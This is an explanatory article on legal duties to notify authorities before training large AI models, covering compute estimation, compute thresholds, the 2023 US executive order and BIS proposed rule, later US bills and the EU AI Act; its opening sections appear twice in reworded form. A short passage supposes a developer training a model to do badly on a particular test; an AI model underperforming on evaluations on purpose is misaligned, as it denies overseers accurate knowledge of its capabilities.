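# Notice before training: rules that use planned computing power to act before an AI model exists

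## What can be known about an AI model before it is trained?

Notice before training is a duty on AI developers to tell a public authority about a planned training run before it starts or finishes. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called its architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters step by step until the output improves, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Officials and legislators in the United States, the European Union and California have written rules that use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

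These figures count total operations, not operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

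Authorities worry about what a model can do, and counting the arithmetic operations used to train it measures that only indirectly. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A rule that applies earlier therefore has to be based on something that already exists at the planning stage.

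### From plan to release

A developer first works out roughly how large a model it wants and what hardware it can get. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, linked in a computing cluster so that they can work on one model together, and the developer must buy or rent them well in advance. The developer then begins pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data.

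What the developer knows grows along the way. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out a typical sequence:

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Architecture concepts, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it can obtain |
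| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and architecture that have held up in tests |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute, with certainty |

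The timings are approximate because companies publish little about how they work, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They also warn that the sequence may not last, since a developer that keeps updating one model indefinitely has no clear start date for a training run.

Pretraining is followed by post-training, which covers everything else the developer does to the model, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Only after post-training can the developer test the abilities that users will eventually encounter. The company's own staff then usually use the model before the public does, and this period can be long. In early December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that charts from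 the AI company Anthropic showed three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November. Models in internal use can already help with AI development. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation of those systems.

A developer has a fair idea of a model's size months before pretraining, but can only forecast its abilities until there is something to test.

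### Estimating training compute in advance

The two standard ways to estimate the computing power a planned training run will use appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Both need only information that the developer has before the run begins.

One method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

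A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. About two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and about four are for the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to correct each parameter. If only part of the model is active for any one token, as in mixture-of-experts designs, only the active parameters count.

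Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compared this figure with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation that long texts require. The result was 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher.

The other method starts from the hardware:

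training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed here means a chip's theoretical peak, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a developer plans to run such a cluster for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, and expects 40% utilisation:

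16,384 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results agree well, but I chose a plausible duration and utilisation for a run of this size, so their agreement does not test the method.

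## What can be known about an AI model before it is trained?

Notice before training is a duty on AI developers to tell a public authority about a planned training run before the run starts or finishes. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called its architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters step by step until the output improves, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. Officials and legislators in the United States, the European Union and California have written rules that use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

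These figures are total numbers of operations, not speeds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

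Authorities worry about what a model can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is only an indirect measure of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Rules that apply earlier use planned computation because they have to rely on something that already exists at the planning stage.

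### From plan to release

A developer first decides roughly how large a model it wants and works out what hardware it can get. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, linked in a computing cluster so they can work on one model together. The developer must buy or rent these chips well in advance. It then begins pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data.

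What the developer knows grows along the way. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out a typical sequence:

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Architecture concepts, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it can obtain |
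| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and architecture that have held up in tests |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute, with certainty |

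The timings are approximate because companies publish little about how they work, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They also warn that the sequence may not last, because a developer that keeps updating one model indefinitely has no clear start date for a training run.

After pretraining, the developer continues to change the model through post-training. This includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Only after post-training can the developer test the abilities that users will eventually encounter. The company's staff then usually work with the model before the public does, and this period can be long. In early December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that charts from the AI company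 Anthropic showed three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November. Developers also put such models to work. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors.

Months before pretraining, a developer has a fair idea of how large a model will be, but can only forecast its abilities until there is something to test.

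### Estimating training compute in advance

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the two standard ways to estimate how much computing power a planned training run will use. A developer can apply both before the run begins.

One method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

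A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training uses on each token, added up over two passes. In the forward pass, the model produces its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to correct each parameter, which takes about four. In mixture-of-experts designs, where only part of the model is active for any one token, only the active parameters count.

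Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compared this figure with a detailed calculation that accounts for, among other things, the extra computation that long texts require. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, which is only slightly higher.

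The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed here means a chip's theoretical peak, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish, and language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a developer plans to run such a cluster for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, and expects 40% utilisation:

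16,384 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The duration and utilisation are illustrative, so the close match with the first result does not test the method. If utilisation were 20%, the total would be 2.0 × 10^25; at 60% it would be 5.9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report a better test, in which the two methods' estimates for 23 models with enough published detail to use both differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training is complete. Errors of this size matter a good deal when a developer has planned a run to land just under a threshold, but hardly at all when the run is several times above or below it.

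There is less agreement on what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, reasoning that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data. The choice made almost no practical difference in 2024, but it matters more now. Erben and colleagues put the post-training share for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, at about 20%.

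The cost of a training run can also be estimated from its compute. Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumes H100 chips running at a lower numerical precision, which doubles their peak speed, with 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, or roughly $104 million with an allowance for failed attempts and faults. The prices are from 2024, but costs of this order explain why developers plan such runs carefully.

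### From compute to capability

Compute came to stand in for capability because of a regularity in pretraining. A language model in pretraining predicts the next token over and over, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so; lower is better. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that link this loss to compute, to the number of parameters and to the amount of data. In simplified form:

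loss = floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, and a and b are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss above the floor by the same proportion. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a run many times larger. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the curve from the smaller models predicted the final loss very accurately.

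However, nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it will write working malware or help with a dangerous experiment. Average performance across many tasks tends to improve as loss falls, but performance on individual tasks is erratic. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On some other tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while.

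Some researchers dispute that the jumps are real. A test that gives no credit for an almost correct sum will show a sudden jump even if the model has been getting steadily closer to the right answer, while a finer measure would show gradual improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, as when a sum has to be exactly right or a self-driving car must not crash. The dispute changes little for an authority, because even if every dangerous ability has a measure that would show gradual improvement, somebody has to identify that measure before the training run, which Heim and Koessler describe as a complex problem in itself.

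Post-training further weakens the link between loss and capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Japanese site oaoage gives some of the numbers in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with capability scored on an index that Anthropic uses. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A developer who had forecast these losses perfectly and ranked the models by them would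 still have put some in the wrong order.

### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it as the best first test available, largely for its practical advantages.

Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, companies already have reason to estimate compute accurately before they start, so a legal duty to report the estimate would mostly require information they already have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, so the rules would not cover small firms and universities.

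Outsiders can also check computing power, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the architecture or the data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

Finally, a developer who cuts compute but keeps the same architecture and training method gets a weaker model, which is less of a concern anyway. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test and lose little of commercial value. The argument about compute holds only while methods do not improve. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as gradual progress and not as evasion.

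Given these strengths and weaknesses, Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should select models for scrutiny but should not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. That decision should wait for evaluations of the model itself. If a harmless model crosses a threshold that only triggers scrutiny, its developer has to fill in forms and run some tests. If the threshold also determined the safeguards, the developer would have to pay for safeguards the model didn't need. Heim and Koessler make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, provided the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. They point to similar filters in other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to select the online platforms that must assess their risks.

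Later work has mostly kept to this position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several well-known shortcomings of compute and concludes that thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts them for screening at the training stage but not for governing what happens afterwards.

### Notice, preparation and permission

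Once a planned training run crosses a threshold, the law can impose three kinds of duty on the developer. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell an authority about the run but leaves the developer free to proceed. A duty to prepare requires the developer to have safeguards in place by a certain point, such as protection against theft before training begins, or an audit or risk assessment of the plan. A permission requirement forbids the run until an authority agrees.

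Permission is the most demanding of these and exists mostly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification, four of which name thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10^25; another would prohibit runs above 10^24 and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22. Heim and Koessler's condition fits notification best. Compute alone is not enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and this matters more when a duty places a heavier burden on the developer.

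The duties also differ in how much they depend on the authority acting quickly. Lead time is the time between when an authority learns of a planned model and when that model could first do harm. Response time is how long the authority needs to understand a notice, decide and act. A duty to notify prevents harm only if the lead time is longer than the response time, or if the developer changes its behaviour because somebody is watching. A duty to prepare can work even when the authority is slow, because the developer has to act in any case. Under a permission rule, the developer must wait for approval, so a slow authority delays the training run.

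Lead time can end before release, since staff may already be using the model inside the company, and a thief could copy it earlier still. Response time is harder to estimate. In an illustration by Erben and colleagues, an authority needs four weeks to set up its testing equipment and assign experts. If it receives notice one week before a ten-week run, and harm becomes possible when the run ends, it has eleven weeks and can be ready with seven to spare. On Clark's assumptions, though, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. One week's notice would then give a lead time of about three weeks, and the authority would still be setting up when the run ended.

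## What did the 2023 US executive order ask of companies planning large training runs?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, so this one did not itself impose duties on AI companies. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from those companies.

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Helping non-experts to make biological weapons is one such task. Nobody can be sure before training that a model will meet this definition, so the order covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" *potential*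 dual-use models, and used a compute threshold to identify those models.

### The reporting duties

Companies had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. This was the requirement that amounted to notice before training. They also had to report who held a model's weights (its trained parameters), how those weights were protected, and the results of any red-team tests they had run, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour and other flaws. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

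The Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical thresholds and update them regularly. Until then, the threshold was 10^26 operations. Both integer and floating-point operations counted, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The order covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, wording that was poorly suited to a duty about plans because a planned model has not been trained yet. The Commerce Department later corrected this in its proposed rule.

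For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. These models usually need far less compute than large language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. But the lower threshold also brings in developers with much smaller budgets. Clark estimated that a 10^26 run would cost about $69 million. On the same assumptions, a 10^23 run would cost about $69,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

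A separate duty applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they meant to train a model on it. The order defined such a cluster by three conditions:

- its machines stood in a single data centre
- network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them
- its theoretical peak was 10^20 operations per second

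Reaching a peak of 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10^15 operations per second each. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The duty to report clusters could reveal capacity that no developer had mentioned, but it did not cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. The 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have about a sixth of the capacity at which a cluster had to be reported. At 40% utilisation, they would still reach 10^26 operations in about 177 days. The government would have depended entirely on the developer to report such a run.

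The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have to identify the customer. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a model counted if its training run used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the three conditions above. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. This part of the order relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

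### The legal authority

The order required reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president take steps to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. One provision allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and to inspect records. The president had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly uses it to survey industries that matter to the military.

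Opponents of the order objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure defence supplies, not to let the government supervise commercial software. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and how well their developers protected them against attack. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models.

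The argument is strongest for basic facts, such as how many companies are able to train the largest models. Counting them is much like any other survey of industrial capacity, which the Act expressly allows. Treating a test for self-replication as a question about defence supply is more of a stretch, although BIS connected such tests to the threat from hostile states and other groups. The choice of law also limited what the government could do with a notice, because the provision BIS relied on is a power to gather information and does not provide for licensing a training run.

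### From a single survey to quarterly filings

BIS began by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey gave the government information from a single moment, but a company's plans can change within weeks.

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule that would have replaced the survey with regular filings, and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a cluster above the hardware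 threshold, or if they planned to do either within six months.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of activities planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer the questions that BIS sends in reply | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete filing | 14 days after BIS points it out |
| Answer further questions to clarify a response | 7 days, with extensions on request |
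| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notification, if no activity is planned or under way |

A filing due on 15 April, for example, had to include everything planned up to 15 October. The first filing was just an email identifying the planned activities. Companies gave the details later, in answers to BIS's questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results and anything else bearing on safety or national security. BIS set itself no deadline for sending those questions. A run could therefore be well under way before BIS knew much beyond its existence, and a plan made just after one filing date could go unreported until the next.

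If a company reported a run in April and sent nothing in July, BIS could not tell whether the company had no further plans or had neglected to file. The seven negative statements addressed this problem. Under the rule, the company would have had to confirm every quarter, for almost two years, that it had nothing to report. A company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to file these statements, so BIS still could not have told why it had sent nothing.

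BIS also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid the duty by spreading a cluster over several sites. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, so the quarterly duty would not have applied to them at the lower threshold.

BIS's proposed rule did not define what counts as a plan, which matters because developers often settle the final configuration only days before training. Suppose that in April a developer expects to use between 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations in September. The rule also did not state whether that developer had to file, and it contained no margin of error like the European Commission's 30%.

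The rule also left unclear how to add up the operations. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is broader than the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler favour. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule did not specify whether a developer had to combine pretraining with a later round of reinforcement learning if each stayed below 10^26 operations.

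### How heavy was the burden?

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the general threshold. BIS expected the number of companies to grow, but noted that raising the thresholds could limit the growth.

BIS estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would have spent about $67,000 a year, around 0.1% of Clark's figure for a single 10^26 run. Even if the work had taken several times as long as BIS estimated, the cost would have been minor for companies of this size.

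A more serious objection concerns confidentiality. A list of every large American training run planned for the next six months would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act protects such information from disclosure, but it could still be stolen.

The reporting requirement would have given the government information but very little control. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule let officials stop, delay or attach conditions to a training run, and a company could start without waiting for a reply. The company had to describe its security measures, but the reporting requirement set no minimum standard for them. If a notice had alarmed BIS, officials could have asked more questions, warned other agencies or tried to persuade the company, but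 they would have needed some other legal power to halt the run.

### Proposals to strengthen the rule

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the rule but wanted it to go further. Its response to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), made five recommendations. Some concerned reporting on models that companies already had. Companies would include an up-to-date account of their safety and security practices in each quarterly report, and would disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. Red-team reports would include raw data and unusual results, because averages can hide the rare failures that matter most, for example in tests of whether a model will help with biological attacks. The reports would also describe the testers' expertise and any conflicts of interest, without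 naming the testers.

BIS would have learned much more about existing models from these changes, but little more about planned ones. The other recommendations are more relevant to notice before training. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees to report national security risks directly to BIS, bypassing their employer. An employee could have used it to report a large run that the company had left out of its filing.

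The Institute also wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chip makers would report big purchases, data centres would report the number and type of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they had used. BIS could then compare a developer's account with those of its suppliers. Security features built into the chips would eventually provide a further check on where they were and how their owners used them. The registry would have addressed the proposed rule's greatest weakness, its reliance on companies' own reports, but BIS would have had to handle far more data from many more firms. None of the five recommendations would have given BIS the power to stop a training run.

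### Revocation and what followed

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed rule, so the quarterly filings never became compulsory. The Defense Production Act did not change, and a later president could in principle use it again for the same purpose.

No federal rule has required notice before training since then. The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Classified tests of a model's abilities in cyber operations determine whether it is covered, so the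 process begins only after at least some training has taken place.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The administration had rebuilt only part of what it had dismantled, and the new policy applied at a later point in development. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. By August, Warner and four colleagues were asking how the scheme worked and calling the standards for judging a model's risk to national security opaque (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

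The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The first layer applies during training, but the reports go to the board, and no layer involves telling the government about a planned run. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that it refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

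Several bills in Congress would impose binding duties, mostly at a later stage than the 2023 order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is a much heavier duty than sending a quarterly email. The threshold works as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but the testing applies to finished models.

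Warner's own bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would also have to give the weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before a model enters commerce, and would face fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the bill identifies these models by capability rather than compute, and that developers would not need approval to release them. A capability definition is poorly suited to notice before training because a developer planning a run can only guess whether the model will meet it.

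Other drafts focus on publishing safety plans or on intervening when a model proves dangerous. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes how the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 borrows safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports from state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would give officials a blocking power that the 2023 order lacked, but they would still need some way to learn about a model in time to use it.

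The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July 2026, comes closest to the 2023 order in the models it covers. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it counts both the original training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), which settles one question that BIS had left open. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A company preparing its first run of this size would therefore not meet the definition until training began, whereas the 2023 order applied as soon as a company showed that it intended to develop such a model.

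## When must a developer tell the European Commission about a planned model?

A company that intends to offer a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The deadline usually falls before training ends, and sometimes before it begins. This duty comes from the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2025, whereas the quarterly filings planned in the US have not taken effect. The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2023 US order.

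The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The provider's location makes no difference, so an American company that trains a model in Texas must give the same notice as a French one if it plans to offer the model in the EU.

### From the threshold to the notice

The AI Act's strictest duties for model providers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. This harm can spread through the many products built on those models.

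Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a planned model for such capabilities, so the article adds a presumption that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may change this threshold and may also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

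Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The final clause creates a duty of notice before training. Without it, a provider could wait until the computing power used in training had passed 10^25 floating-point operations.

The reasoning behind them is in Recital 112. Recitals form the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties. Providers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. The recital specifically mentions models that a provider plans to release as open source, because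 safeguards are harder to impose once anybody can download the model.

The recital refers only to what providers know before training is *completed*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, because planning and allocation happen before then. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the Act differently has to be ready to defend its reading.

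### What goes into the estimate

Providers may use either standard method to estimate training compute, working from the model's design or from the hardware. The Commission's count includes the compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data, even data that the provider later discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging the weights of older models, it must include the compute used to train them. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so switching to low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

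Providers may leave out the compute they spend on safety tests, on failed experiments whose results they discard, and on exploratory research that only teaches their staff something. They may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one. A company could therefore train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and distil it into a product with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the parent's answers. The product would be below the threshold, although it would inherit some of the parent's ability. Whether the parent requires a notice depends on how the Act treats models that never leave the company.

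A provider that expects to use 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP could finish at 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold, and still be within the permitted 30% margin of error. Under the guidelines, the provider should therefore keep tracking its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. If it learns that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks from then to notify the Commission.

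The duty can also apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. The Commission treats that company as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff for modifying it would be roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the company uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission regards everything the original provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, so a later upgrade by that provider does not appear to require a second notice.

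### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 does not define when something "becomes known". According to the guidelines, a notice may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should make their estimate before the run, though no date is set for it, and notify within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold.

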